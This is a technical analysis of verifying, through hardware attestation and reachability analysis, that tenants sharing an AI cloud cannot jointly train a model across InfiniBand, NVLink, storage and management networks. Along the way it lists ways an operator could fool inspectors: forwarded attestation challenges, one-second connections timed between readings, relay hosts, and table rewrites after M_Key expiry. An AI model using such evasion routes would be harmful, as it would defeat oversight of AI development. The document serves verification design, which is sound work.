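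But the configuration hashes are very unlikely to cover the P_Key table, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for them that have to match cards in many different clouds. These values are in files called CoRIMs, which anyone can get from an NVIDIA service for the three ConnectX cards and BlueField-3, according to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*. The ConnectX-9 file includes values for all four configuration hashes. Each cloud assigns its own partition numbers and changes them whenever a tenant comes or goes, so if the hashes covered the P_Key table, a correctly configured card in a working cloud would almost never match the published value.

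The same argument doesn't work for the ConnectX-9's hardware configuration hashes, because NVIDIA publishes no reference values for them. However, it would be odd to call a partition table hardware configuration when software rewrites it during normal operation. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that the manifest files include only measurements that "affect the security of the device". NVIDIA may consider a card secure even if it belongs to two tenants' partitions.

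A verifier would want to know that the card's firewall against subnet management packets is on, but the ConnectX-9 table has no entry named after it. One of the configuration hashes might reflect the firewall setting, but only NVIDIA could tell a verifier which hash that is and what its value is when the firewall is on.

### The other cards

The table in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* is nearly identical to the one for ConnectX-9. One difference is that NVIDIA does publish a reference value for the ConnectX-8's general hardware configuration.

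The ConnectX-7 reports much less. Its original table has five hashes. One covers the chip's security parameters, which are fixed by fuses and the board's wiring. The others cover the first replaceable code, the secondary boot code, the code that runs in normal operation, and a list of hashes. Firmware released after April 2025 adds the format version and the model, and NVIDIA plans to add the debug token status in future firmware. The table has no entry for firmware configuration, so the question about hidden P_Keys doesn't apply.

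BlueField-3 signs 11 entries, listed in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*. They are the format version, three firmware hashes (for the security controller, the network part and the Arm processor cores), two hashes of counters that prevent a return to older firmware, four hashes of security configuration, and the device model. An earlier edition of the document described support as coming in a future release, but the current edition does not.

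The security configuration hashes are specific to each card and have no published reference values. A verifier could record them during an inspection and later check that they haven't changed, without knowing what they represent.

The BlueField-3's attestation report may also omit the software that manages the routing tables separating tenants on the front-end network. The operator runs this software on the card's Arm cores. The report has a hash for the Arm *firmware* but no separate entry for the operating system or the routing software. Unless NVIDIA uses "firmware" more broadly than usual, an operator could install modified routing software without changing any of the 11 entries. A ConnectX card's report at least identifies the code that enforces the unknown table, but a BlueField-3's may leave out part of that code.

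### What one valid report establishes

Suppose a verifier challenges the ConnectX-9 in host A1, which tenant A rents, and every check succeeds. The signature shows that a key certified by NVIDIA signed this verifier's nonce, so the card is genuine. The hashes match NVIDIA's reference values, so the card booted approved firmware. The debug bits are all zero, so nobody has used a debug token since the last reset.

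The verifier can also use what is known about that firmware. The InfiniBand standard requires network cards to check the partition key (P_Key) of incoming packets, so the card will presumably enforce its P_Key table. But the report doesn't show what is in the table.

In the four-host example from the discussion of partition keys, the operator could join the two tenants by adding 0x8102 to A1's table or by changing A1's default key from 0x7FFF to 0xFFFF. Reports from before and after either change would contain the same measurements and differ only in the nonce and signature.

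The verifier can also get the table from the subnet manager or from a program on the server, but neither is much use here. The operator controls the subnet manager, the tenant controls the server, and the card signs neither copy of the table.

The table also doesn't show where the card is. Indexes 17 and 51 identify the card's model, and index 50 includes an identifier for the individual card, but no entry identifies the server, switch port or tenant. The table also omits the GUID, which the subnet manager uses to assign cards to partitions. A dishonest operator could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine card in a different server, and the response would have a valid signature. Inspectors would need a separate record that links each card's certificate to its GUID and its location in the hall.

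Even the positive conclusions depend on the attestation hardware being secure. The hashes identify the code that the card loaded, so they don't change if someone later exploits a flaw in that code while it runs. Anyone who extracted a card's private key could sign any measurements. Researchers have extracted keys from some TPMs and processors, in several cases with physical access to the machine, and an operator has unlimited physical access.

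Card attestation is still useful. If a card eventually included its P_Key table in a signed report, the verifier would need to know that the firmware had reported the table accurately, and the existing measurements already provide that assurance.

### GPU reports

GPU makers developed attestation mainly for confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data while processing it so the operator can't read it. A user of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs outlines the procedure in a forum question, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The user generates a nonce and asks the driver for a report. The driver gets signed measurements from a processor inside the GPU using SPDM, as the network cards do. The user then checks the certificate, the signature and the measurements, which cover the driver and the firmware that starts the GPU.

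A forum question is a weak source for the details, but in general the measurements identify software, as they do for network cards. They can help show that a declared accelerator is genuine, but they don't show what its server can contact.

It is less clear how well confidential computing works across several GPUs, but the answer matters little for ruling out joint training. A report that covers all eight GPUs in tenant A's server describes only that server, and it would be equally valid if the server were exchanging gradients with tenant B. Encryption could make verification harder, since it hides the tenant's work from an honest operator too.

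### What InfiniBand switches report

A verifier who distrusts the tenants would prefer evidence from switches. A managed switch contains a small ordinary computer that runs the operating system and a separate switching chip that forwards packets. On NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, the computer has a TPM, the same kind of protected chip that records a server's boot process.

The TPM stores its measurements in numbered platform configuration registers, or PCRs. NVIDIA's *TPM*, a page in its InfiniBand switch manual, describes three:

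- PCR 0 covers the firmware that starts the computer.
- PCR 4 covers the boot loaders and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The firmware measures the first loader, called Shim. Shim measures the second, GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel.
- PCR 7 covers the Secure Boot policy, including the certificates that determine which software the computer accepts.

To get a report, an administrator runs a command with a list of registers and a nonce, and the TPM signs the register values. NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* also describes how to export the event log, which lists the individual measurements. The verifier can repeat the hashing from the log and compare the result with the signed register value. If they match, nobody has altered the relevant log entries.

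The record stops at the kernel, and the subnet manager programs the switch's P_Key tables after that, so the three registers have the same values whether the tables are right or wrong. The registers also wouldn't reveal a modified program that the operating system starts later.

Another problem is that NVIDIA's InfiniBand switch manual does not describe signed firmware measurements for the switching chip, which checks the partition keys. As of June 2026, the manual's overview page, *Attestation* (2026), lists only the TPM. The equivalent page for NVLink switches, NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2025), also lists SPDM. In the GB200 switch tray, a separate root-of-trust chip measures the firmware of the NVLink switch chips and signs those measurements. Similar chips do the same for the management controller and other parts.

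InfiniBand switches are the best place to collect evidence because tenants can't reach them, but they currently provide weaker evidence than network cards. A ConnectX card can identify the firmware that checks partition keys, but it sits inside a server that the tenant controls. A switch's documented report covers only the start-up of the computer beside the chip that checks the keys.

### Missing reference values in the GB200 switch tray

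The GB200 switch tray connects GPUs over NVLink and isn't part of the InfiniBand network. It is a useful example because NVIDIA documents how a verifier should check it, and because some of the reference values are missing.

NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists PCRs 0 to 7 for the tray but provides reference values only for 0 and 7. PCR 4 covers the boot loaders and the kernel, so a verifier gets a signed value for them but has no official value to compare it with. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any of the tray's SPDM measurements that lack a reference value. A verifier who treated the PCRs the same way would accept any kernel that the Secure Boot policy allowed. A verifier would do better to take a reference value from a switch that inspectors had set up themselves.

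NVLink also has partitions, which determine which GPUs can reach each other's memory. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, which covers the newer switch chip, has entries much like those for ConnectX-8. They include firmware hashes, configuration hashes and debug tokens, but no list of the GPUs in each partition.

### Ethernet switches and other makers

NVIDIA's attestation manual doesn't list the company's Ethernet switches among the supported devices. According to a note in the InfiniBand manual, the command for exporting TPM results is "pruned on CL, HBN". The note doesn't define these abbreviations, but they probably stand for Cumulus Linux, which runs on NVIDIA's Ethernet switches, and Host-Based Networking, its routing software for BlueField cards. If so, neither offers this command, although either could have another way to produce a report. An operator who uses NVIDIA's Ethernet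 switches to separate tenants would have to ask the company what the switches can sign.

Other Ethernet switch makers describe similar systems. Extreme Networks' *Measured Boot* explains that the company's SLX devices hash each stage of the boot process before running it and add the result to a TPM. A remote server then checks the values, and administrators get a warning if something is wrong. These measurements cover the device's firmware and software.

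Measured boot on Arista's switches may come closer to what a verifier needs. Sun (2025) summarizes it as hashing "system components and configurations", without specifying which configurations. If they include the settings file that the switch loads at start-up, the measurement might cover VLANs and the lists of routes that each tenant's table imports. But it would only cover the settings at boot, which an administrator can change while the switch is running. A verifier would also have no published reference value to compare the measurement with, because the file differs between operators.

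In April 2026, Arista also described support for attestz, a set of services for remotely checking the TPM registers of network devices. Its companion, enrollz, verifies the identity of a switch's TPM and replaces the certificates the switch's owner has installed. Both should make it easier to collect reports from a large network, but the reports still consist of register values.

The documents from NVIDIA, Arista and Extreme Networks do not describe any feature that signs a switch's live VLAN membership or routing tables. Another maker may already offer one, so a regulator drafting a technical standard should ask every major supplier before assuming that the feature has to be invented.

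### The internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has two documents on attesting routers and switches. They could save a verifier from learning a different procedure for each manufacturer.

*TPM-based Network Device Remote Integrity Verification* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2022) describes a workflow for checking the firmware and software installed on a network device that has a TPM or an equivalent. The draft later became RFC 9683. *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-based Remote Attestation Procedures using TPMs* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2022) defines the commands for requesting the evidence for such checks and a format for returning it, including the measurement logs. That draft became RFC 9684.

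The authors' employers include Juniper, Cisco, the US National Security Agency and Huawei. Engineers from both the United States and China worked on the command format, which may help with a treaty between the two countries.

The workflow covers a device's firmware and software, so a switch that follows it can prove which version of its operating system it booted. The workflow does not cover the switch's VRF tables or the route targets that decide whether tenant A's routes reach tenant B. Operators and switch makers could use the same kind of challenge and signature for those tables, but they would first have to agree on what to measure and when to measure it again.

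## How could the partition itself be attested?

No manufacturer appears to document a network card or switch that signs its own live partition table, so anyone who wants an attested partition has to build it from parts. Some parts are on sale, others exist as designs for different purposes, and a few would need new firmware from the manufacturer.

For an InfiniBand back-end network, a verifier would have to establish seven things. In the table, "conceivable" means that the step needs no new science but has no known working version.

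| What the verifier has to establish | Status | Nearest thing available |
|---|---|---|
| Which card has which GUID and switch port | Conceivable; inspectors could do it by hand | Factory lists of GUIDs |
| That cards and switches run known firmware | Exists for cards; undocumented for InfiniBand switching chips | Signed firmware hashes |
| What each live P_Key table contains | Conceivable | The subnet manager's unsigned copy |
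| What is at the other end of every cable | Exists unsigned; designed in signed form for routers | Cabling checks |
| Which GPUs use which cards | Conceivable | Separate certificates for GPUs and cards |
| Whether data can get from A to B | Exists | Network verification tools |
| That nothing changed between readings | Conceivable for partition tables | Clocks and counters in TPMs |

These steps depend on each other. A signed partition table is of little use unless the verifier knows the location of the card that signed it, and even a perfect set of tables doesn't prove that the partition was still in place a minute later.

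### Tying a certificate to a place

No signed document connects a card's certificate to its GUID, so a verifier can have a valid report from a card and still not know which line of the partition file applies to that card.

The simplest remedy is a register. While workers fit out the hall, inspectors challenge each card and record its certificate, its GUID, its server and the switch port it is cabled to. A network of 1,024 servers with eight single-port cards each would need 8,192 entries, and someone would have to correct the register whenever a card failed. A better remedy would be for the card to include its current GUID in its signed measurements, because a changed GUID would then appear in the next report. The ConnectX-9 has room for this because its measurement table has 31 unused entries.

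Operators already check cabling with software, using the fixed topology file on InfiniBand and commercial products on Ethernet. *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from the vendor Netris, describes a product that continuously compares the live Ethernet links, both between switches and to servers, with the operator's declared design. It raises an alert if a port has the wrong neighbour. This helps an honest operator find a misplugged cable, but it is weak evidence for an outsider because the operator both writes the design and receives the alert.

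In a signed version, the devices at the two ends of a cable would challenge each other. A1's card would send a nonce down the cable, and the switch would return a signature over the nonce, its own identity and the port number. The switch would challenge the card in the same way. Each device would then put its neighbour's answer in its own attestation report, and the verifier would accept the cable if the two reports agreed. Every other live port on the switch needs the same check, since a port without a matching report leads to an undeclared device.

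Engineers have designed something close to this for routers. Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Path Routing*, describe how neighbouring devices can decide whether to trust the link between them:

1. A verifier checks a router's TPM evidence and signs its conclusions.
2. The router passes those conclusions to its neighbour, along with a fresh TPM signature. The draft calls this bundle a "Stamped Passport".
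3. The neighbour checks that the router's state still matches the conclusions, and then includes the link in the trusted network or leaves it out.

The two devices repeat the exchange while the link is up. The conclusions must cover the router's hardware, identity and software. The format's optional configuration field could hold a verdict on partition tables, though somebody would have to define that verdict. The proposal's prospects look poor for now, because the draft from Birkholz and colleagues expired in January 2026 and no IETF working group had adopted it.

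A similar problem is that the verifier's claim is about GPUs, but the partition tables describe network cards. GPUs and cards have separate certificates, and neither certificate identifies the other device. If the operator moved eight GPUs to another server, all their certificates would remain valid. A server could also contain an undeclared ninth network card. The management controller could sign an inventory of everything plugged into the server, but the operator controls that too. Until GPUs and cards can attest to each other, inspectors would have to look inside the servers.

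### Signing the live tables

A typical P_Key table has room for 128 two-byte entries, or 256 bytes in total. SPDM, the protocol the cards use for attestation, lets a device return raw values as well as hashes. Raw values are better here because a verifier can only use a hash to confirm a table it already expects, while the raw table also contains the membership bits needed to work out who can talk to whom. The attestation report should also include related settings, above all whether the switch checks keys and whether the card's firewall against management packets is on.

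The card and the switch port next to it should sign the same list of keys. If the switch enforces its table, an extra key lets the tenants connect only when it is on both devices. The switch's signature matters more, although switches have weaker attestation than cards today.

Signing settings would fit the purpose of existing standards. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay list code, configuration and credentials as the three things a TPM can record. They note that administrators may want to confirm that a device's working settings match the intended ones. But they mean settings that survive a restart, whereas the subnet manager writes partition tables while the network is running. Their workflow also excludes connectivity and defers continuous attestation of running software.

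Cloud software doesn't fill the gap. NICo gets its list of partitions from UFM, the subnet manager's software, which NVIDIA describes as the authoritative source. On BlueField cards, by contrast, an agent reports the settings that the card has applied, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations*. That is closer to what a verifier needs, because the report comes from the device that enforces the settings. But the agent is still the operator's software, and NVIDIA doesn't describe the agent's reports as signed with the card's hardware key.

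### A fifth host

Suppose the verifier has signed tables from all four hosts in the earlier example. A third customer then rents a host called C1, and the operator adds it to both tenants' partitions.

| Host | Keys in its table |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0x7FFF, 0x8101 |
| B1 and B2 | 0x7FFF, 0x8102 |
| C1 | 0x7FFF, 0x8101, 0x8102 |

Tenant A's hosts still can't send anything directly to tenant B's, so a verifier who checks them pair by pair will find nothing wrong. But A1 can send gradients to C1, and C1 can forward them to B1 with a program that needs no special privileges. A 400 Gbit/s port can send and receive at full speed at the same time, so C1 could relay a 50 GB update in about a second.

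C1's tables don't have to look suspicious. In NICo, a tenant can put each of a server's InfiniBand ports in a different partition. If C1 had two ports, one could hold 0x8101 and the other 0x8102, and each table would look like an ordinary customer's. The verifier therefore has to know which cards share a server. (NICo's ownership check would stop a third customer from building this bridge, so the operator would have to edit UFM directly or use other software.)

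Some fifth hosts serve a legitimate purpose. Netris describes a management server in its own private network, which operators connect to every tenant's network so it can install and maintain machines. Operators rely on routing policies to stop the server from carrying traffic between tenants.

### From tables to capacity

To find such chains, the verifier treats the network as a graph. Each server is a node, and an edge joins two servers if any of their ports have matching keys. Two rules then determine who can reach whom:

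reach(X, Y) if X can send to Y directly

reach(X, Y) if reach(X, Z) and reach(Z, Y) for some Z

Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, use the same pair of rules to check whether someone could log in to one cloud machine and from there reach another. A computer applies the rules until they produce no new connections. Six of the ten pairs among the five hosts can communicate directly, and once the rules include C1 as an intermediary, all ten pairs can communicate either directly or through it.

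A yes-or-no test would fail every InfiniBand cloud, though, because every host can reach the subnet manager. The verifier has to calculate cross-tenant capacity instead. Each edge gets the speed of its slower port, and each server gets a limit on how fast it can forward data. The calculation represents each server as a receiving node and a sending node, joined by an edge whose speed is that limit. The capacity is then the smallest cut between A's machines and B's.

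Suppose every host has one 400 Gbit/s port, and rate limits cap the subnet manager at 1 Mbit/s. The back-end capacity between A and B is 400 Gbit/s through C1 plus 1 Mbit/s through the manager. If the operator removes C1 from either partition, the capacity falls to 1 Mbit/s. That figure depends on the rate limit, so some device would have to attest the limit too.

An ordinary computer can search the graph in seconds. With 8,192 ports and up to 128 partitions per port, the graph has at most about a million links between ports and partitions.

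### Tools that already compute reachability

Researchers have computed reachability from network settings for well over a decade. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) treat a packet's header as a string of bits and every switch as a function that changes, forwards or drops it. They start with all the headers a sender could produce and apply each device's function in turn. If no headers reach the destination, the two machines can't communicate. They suggest using the method to prove, for example, that two health-care providers on the same physical network can't read each other's packets.

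Their notation also works for partition keys. An "x" stands for a bit that can be 0 or 1, and two patterns overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. A full member of a partition accepts keys whose top bit is 0 or 1, while a limited member accepts only keys whose top bit is 1.

| Packet | Key in the packet | Keys the receiver accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2, tenant A's partition | 1000 0001 0000 0001 | x000 0001 0000 0001 | yes |
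| A1 to B1, tenant A's key | 1000 0001 0000 0001 | x000 0001 0000 0010 | no |
| A1 to B1, default partition | 0111 1111 1111 1111 | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | no |
| The same, after the operator makes A1 a full member | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | yes |

The method catches the one-bit change in the last row, which joins A1 to every other host. To catch C1 as well, the verifier has to model C1 as a device that can turn any packet it receives into any packet it is allowed to send. This worst-case assumption is right for a server whose software the verifier can't see.

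Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown tested their tools on Stanford University's backbone network, where checking reachability between two subnets took 13 seconds. Speed matters more in a cloud, where settings change constantly. In *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (2013), Kazemian, Chang and colleagues explain that earlier checkers couldn't work in real time because they first had to collect the state of the entire network. Their tool, NetPlumber, checks changes as they happen.

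Amazon has used this kind of analysis commercially. Backes and colleagues describe Tiros, a tool that translates a customer's cloud network into logic and uses automated theorem provers to answer questions about it. Tiros uses over 240 rules to describe Amazon's networking, whereas the matching rule for partition keys has two conditions. An InfiniBand partition should therefore be much easier to check than the front-end network beside it.

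On 10,000 real network snapshots, the faster of Tiros' two practical solvers had a median time of 1.39 seconds. It also handled most artificial networks of 100,000 machines. But it needed almost an hour on one network of 10,000 machines, because the query asked for every open path and there were a vast number of them. The other solver took 81 seconds on the same network. A verifier who only needs to know whether any path exists should avoid most of that computing time. Amazon also uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for payment-card security audits, so some auditors already work with computed proofs of separation.

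Batfish is an open-source tool that analyzes a network from a snapshot of its configuration files. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows it tracing traffic between Amazon's cloud and a company's own network. The results are accurate only if the files are, and in a shared cloud the operator supplies them. With signed tables, a verifier could run the same analysis on data the operator couldn't change without detection.

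A tool can also leave out connections that matter. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists the limits of Amazon's current service, which models the configuration and sends no packets. The service ignores IPv6 addresses, so it could miss an open IPv6 path between two machines. It also doesn't report connectivity from traffic mirroring, which copies one machine's packets to another. Customers can analyse paths between accounts only if the accounts belong to the same organisation, which rules out most pairs of unrelated tenants. These limits aren't serious for troubleshooting, but a verifier would need a version that lists anything it doesn't check as a possible connection.

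### Two megabytes of evidence

The amount of data is no obstacle. For 8,192 ports, the complete tables come to

8,192 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.1 MB

That is about the size of one photograph. A second copy from the neighbouring switch ports would double it. The signatures on the cards' tables, at roughly 100 bytes each, would add less than 1 MB. Even if the verifier collected the cards' tables every second, it would receive only about 181 GB a day. A single 400 Gbit/s port could carry that in under four seconds. The small processors that sign the reports may be a tighter limit than the network.

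### Sixty seconds is a long time

The gap between checks is a much bigger problem. NICo checks the partitions every 60 seconds by default. In that time one 400 Gbit/s port can move 3 TB, and the 50 GB update takes only one second. Two tenants who exchange such an update every 500 steps, at 10 seconds per step, need a connection for one second in every 5,000. If the operator opens it just after one reading and closes it before the next, both readings will be correct but will miss the connection.

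NICo checks again about a second after it makes a change, but a direct edit in UFM doesn't trigger this faster check. The operator also sets the interval in its own configuration file.

Taking readings at unpredictable times would help a great deal. Suppose the verifier reads the tables once at a random moment in each minute. It has a 1 in 60 chance of catching any particular one-second connection. Over a 30-day rental the tenants would need about 518 of them, and their chance of never being caught is

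(59/60)^518 ≈ 0.0002

or roughly 1 in 6,000. The devices would have to answer within a fraction of a second, because otherwise the operator could hold back the verifier's request until the connection was closed.

Random readings work only if the connections last long enough. If the tenants spread the update over 64 ports on each side, they need the connection for only 16 milliseconds each time, and the chance of catching them at least once in the month falls to about 13%. The operator would then have to rewrite the tables very quickly, which may be the real limit. Random readings also do little against a one-time handover. A 200 GB model crosses a single port in four seconds, so the verifier has only a 7% chance of seeing the transfer.

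Even an honest operator's partition can have gaps. Netris warns that changes take effect at different speeds on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, which can leave tenants incompletely separated for short periods. A verifier would need a way to tell these gaps from deliberate connections.

### Counters and logs

A hardware change counter could show whether the partition table changed between readings. The device would add one to the counter whenever the table changed, and no command could lower it. If the counter for A1's port read 41 at both the start and end of a rental, and the table was correct both times, then the table was correct throughout. If the counter read 43 at the end, somebody might have opened a connection and closed it again.

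A port's table should rarely change in the middle of a rental. NVIDIA tells operators to treat partition changes in an otherwise steady network as an anomaly, so an honest operator should have few to explain. NICo keeps a version number that goes up whenever a customer's settings change, but the operator's database stores this number, and it covers only changes made through NICo. The verifier therefore needs a counter in the device that enforces the partition.

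A counter can't show what the changes were. An append-only log can, if the device combines hashes the way a TPM does at start-up:

new log value = H(old log value ‖ time ‖ new table)

The device signs the latest value, and the operator supplies the list of tables. If the operator left out a table, the verifier can't reproduce that value.

On an InfiniBand switch, the TPM is in the computer beside the switching chip, so the chip would have to pass every partition change to that computer or keep its own log. Both designs also have to handle restarts, which clear most TPM registers. TPM 2.0 has a clock and a restart counter. Birkholz and colleagues include both values in each passport so that a neighbour can notice a restart, and a partition log could use them too.

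Birkholz and colleagues also recommend that devices send an update whenever their measurements change, so that changes reach the verifier sooner than they would through polling. Updates may fail to arrive on a network the operator controls, but if each signed report included a counter, the next one to arrive would show that an earlier one was missing.

### What attested paths can offer

Several groups have tried to attest the route that packets take. IETF's *Network Attestation for Secure Routing (NASR)*, a proposal for new standards work, argues that methods exist for attesting a single device but that a complete framework for whole paths "remains elusive". In one of its use cases, the shortest network path between Sion and Geneva goes through France, and a Swiss bank may need proof that its data took the longer route inside Switzerland.

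The proposed method combines device attestation with proof of transit, which is cryptographic evidence that a packet passed through particular devices. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), the method can't prove that a packet didn't also pass through other devices. A verifier needs that kind of negative proof to rule out joint training. Signed partition tables are better suited to providing it because they show which packets the switches would drop.

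In an informal poll at the meeting, 47 participants thought the problem was tractable and 52 didn't, while 57 opposed the proposed charter and 34 supported it. IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* lists the effort as concluded since May 2025, although it was also concluded for a while in 2024 before resuming.

*SDNsec* (2016), a research design, lets an operator check afterwards whether its switches forwarded packets according to its policy. In a shared cloud, the policy itself is under suspicion, but a similar check could still expose a switch that signs one table and applies another.

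In *FABRID* (2023), a routing system for the internet, a network can keep its attestation results confidential by giving them to a trusted third party, which checks them and returns only a signed statement that the path meets the user's requirements. *FABRID* also considers publishing the results in an append-only log, but warns that they could reveal sensitive details of the internal network. A cloud operator could publish only hashes of its tables and give the tables to an auditor, who would certify the capacity between A and B without disclosing other customers' partitions.

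### Attesting the controller instead

The verifier could also attest the one program that writes all the tables. Modern server processors can run software in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and they can sign a measurement of that software. The operator could run its subnet manager there with an added rule to refuse any configuration that connects the machines on A's list to those on B's, directly or through a third server. The verifier would then check one machine instead of thousands of ports. OpenSM's source code is public, so outsiders could work out what measurement to expect. The components are commercially available, but an attested subnet manager seems to be only an idea so far.

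Attesting the manager would prove which program sent the commands, but not that the switches accept commands only from that program. For that, the protected manager would have to create the M_Keys itself and never release them, and even that may not be enough. With NVIDIA's recommended 60-second limit, an operator could unplug the protected manager, send a switch a wrong key, wait a minute for the M_Key protection to lapse, and rewrite the tables with an ordinary manager.

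InfiniBand can be set so that the M_Key never expires, which closes this gap but makes recovery harder when the manager does fail. The verifier would also have to know how switches behave after a restart, because a switch that restarts without its M_Key will accept control from the first manager that reaches it. Change counters in the switches would help with both problems. On Ethernet, attesting the controller proves less, since routes can also come from other devices that use BGP.

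### Encryption keys as membership

Another approach is to encrypt each partition's traffic and give the key only to approved cards. A key server would run the process:

1. A card sends its attestation report, which includes a fresh public key.
2. The server checks the firmware and confirms that the card is on tenant A's list.
3. It encrypts the key for A's partition so that only this card can read it, and records the release in a log.
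4. The card encrypts everything it sends with that key and drops any packet that it can't decrypt with it.

The list of released keys then becomes the list of members. If the operator mistakenly puts A1 in B's partition, A1's packets reach B's cards, but the cards can't read them. The verifier can check one log and pay much less attention to the switches.

The strict rule in step 4 is essential because a card that encrypts A's traffic but also accepts unencrypted packets is no more isolated than before. A verifier would have to confirm that the firmware enforces the rule.

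Four existing technologies could supply the encryption. They differ in where the encryption starts and ends.

- MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link separately. Every switch decrypts the packet and encrypts it again for the next link, so MACsec can help confirm who is at the other end of a cable but can't define a tenant's membership across the network.
- IPsec encrypts traffic all the way between two machines. If it runs in the server's operating system, a tenant with root access can copy the keys.
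- PSP, which Google developed, also protects traffic from end to end. It is designed for network cards that handle very large numbers of connections, because the receiving card can recompute each key from a master key instead of storing them all.
- Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and supercomputing networks, has an optional security layer in its transport protocol. It places machines in secure domains that share key material, which makes it the closest match to an encrypted partition.

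All four are for Ethernet or IP networks, so they don't directly protect native InfiniBand traffic. Speed needn't rule out encryption. *RoCE BALBOA* added AES encryption to RDMA over Ethernet on reprogrammable chips and kept up with a 100 Gbit/s link, which is a quarter as fast as the ports in these examples. This shows that encryption at that speed is achievable, but the design isn't finished, because the demonstration used a simple form of AES in which identical blocks of data look identical after encryption.

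Encryption is least effective against tenants who want to cooperate, since they can share any key that their software can read. Keeping the keys inside the cards prevents this sharing, but A's card still has to decrypt incoming data and place it in A's memory, where A can do anything with it. A can send an update to C1 under one key, and C1 can pass it to B1 under another. The key server's log would show that C1 had received both keys, so a careful verifier could find that relay. But the log would have no record of an update that A uploaded to a storage service and B downloaded.

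## Which connections lie outside the attested partition?

Partitions like Oracle's cover only the back-end network, and the same servers have several other connections. Even if the verifier has signed partition tables from every port, a correct list of cables and a change counter that never increased, this evidence shows only that tenant A's machines can't exchange packets with tenant B's over InfiniBand.

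The bandwidth of each remaining path has to be compared with 80 Mbit/s, the rate at which two tenants could jointly train the worked example's 100-billion-parameter model by exchanging 4-bit updates every 500 steps.

### How fast are the other paths?

NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, a current reference design, gives each server two 400 Gbit/s ports to a network that carries both storage and general data-center traffic. Other designs are slower. IP Infusion gives 100 Gbit/s as typical for a storage connection and 1 Gbit/s for management. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) treats 100 Gbit/s as typical for an internet link at the edge of a data center.

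The NVLink figure below is for the A100, and newer GPUs have faster NVLink connections. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the A100's NVLink bandwidth at about 600 GB/s for both directions combined, or about 2.4 Tbit/s each way.

| Path | Typical capacity each way | Multiple of 80 Mbit/s | Evidence that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | 800 Gbit/s per server | 10,000 | Signed routing tables, for direct routes only |
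| Shared storage | 100 Gbit/s per connection | 1,250 | Storage permissions and access logs |
| Internet | 100 Gbit/s per edge link | 1,250 | A rate cap or a record of the traffic |
| NVLink | 2.4 Tbit/s per GPU | 30,000 | Signed NVLink partitions, or whole racks for each tenant |
| Management network | 1 Gbit/s per server | 12.5 | Separate cabling, or signed filter rules |
| Saved weights | One 200 GB file is enough | – | A record of where each run's starting weights came from |

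Even the management network is fast enough for periodic exchange. (Storage and internet traffic often leave the server through the front-end ports, in which case their capacities are part of the front-end figure.)

### NVLink partitions

Several tenants can share one NVLink domain. For example, the operator could rent half of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack to tenant A and half to tenant B. An NVLink partition is a list of GPUs that may reach each other's memory. NVIDIA says a GPU can communicate only with others in its partition.

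These lists do not involve the InfiniBand subnet manager. A separate controller, NMX-C, programs the NVLink switches and identifies GPUs rather than network cards. NICo sends NMX-C the intended partitions and periodically compares them with the actual ones. NICo handles Ethernet and InfiniBand through other programs, and NVIDIA describes the three networks as independent, each configured and checked separately.

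A correct InfiniBand partition is therefore no evidence that the tenants are separated on NVLink. Suppose tenant A's host A1 and tenant B's host B1 are in the same rack, and the operator uses NMX-C to add B1's GPUs to A's NVLink partition. Both hosts keep their correct partition keys, and every signed P_Key table still lists the tenants in separate partitions. But A1's GPUs can now write directly into B1's GPU memory. A's other servers can use this path too, by sending their gradients to A1 over A's InfiniBand partition, and B1 can pass them on to B's other servers over B's.

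NICo shows whether each network's actual settings match the desired ones, and it marks a server as ready only when all of them match. This would catch a half-finished change, but not an operator who had requested the joint partition, because the settings would then match.

NVIDIA's documented reports for NVLink switch chips don't list these partitions, but a verifier could more simply require the operator to rent out whole racks. In this system, an NVLink domain doesn't extend beyond its rack, so if inspectors checked that no NVLink cable leaves the rack, the partition settings inside it wouldn't matter. Tenants who want fewer than 72 GPUs would have to rent more than they need.

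### The management network

Tenants have no legitimate need for the management network. NVIDIA says they can't access it, and NICo installs filters that block their traffic to it. Two tenants could communicate over it only if the operator helped them or made a mistake.

How hard the path is to check depends on the cabling. According to Netris, some operators build a physically separate management network, while others make it an isolated section of the front-end network. Inspectors can trace the cables of a separate network, but in a shared one, routing tables enforce the isolation, and the verifier has to see those tables too.

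The management network is also easy to overlook. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype for monitoring traffic between servers didn't cover it, though they acknowledge that a complete monitor would have to.

### Storage and saved weights

Storage is often shared even when servers aren't. In a common design that Netris describes, the storage systems have a private network that peers with each tenant's network. Tenant A has no route to tenant B, and signed routing tables would confirm this. But if both tenants can open the same folder, A can upload an update and B can download it, as the Covenant participants did over commercial cloud storage.

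Evidence about this path must come from the storage system, which records who may read each file and who has read it. The operator runs that system, so a verifier who distrusts the operator would want an attestation of the storage software, or at least hashes of its logs taken as the software writes them.

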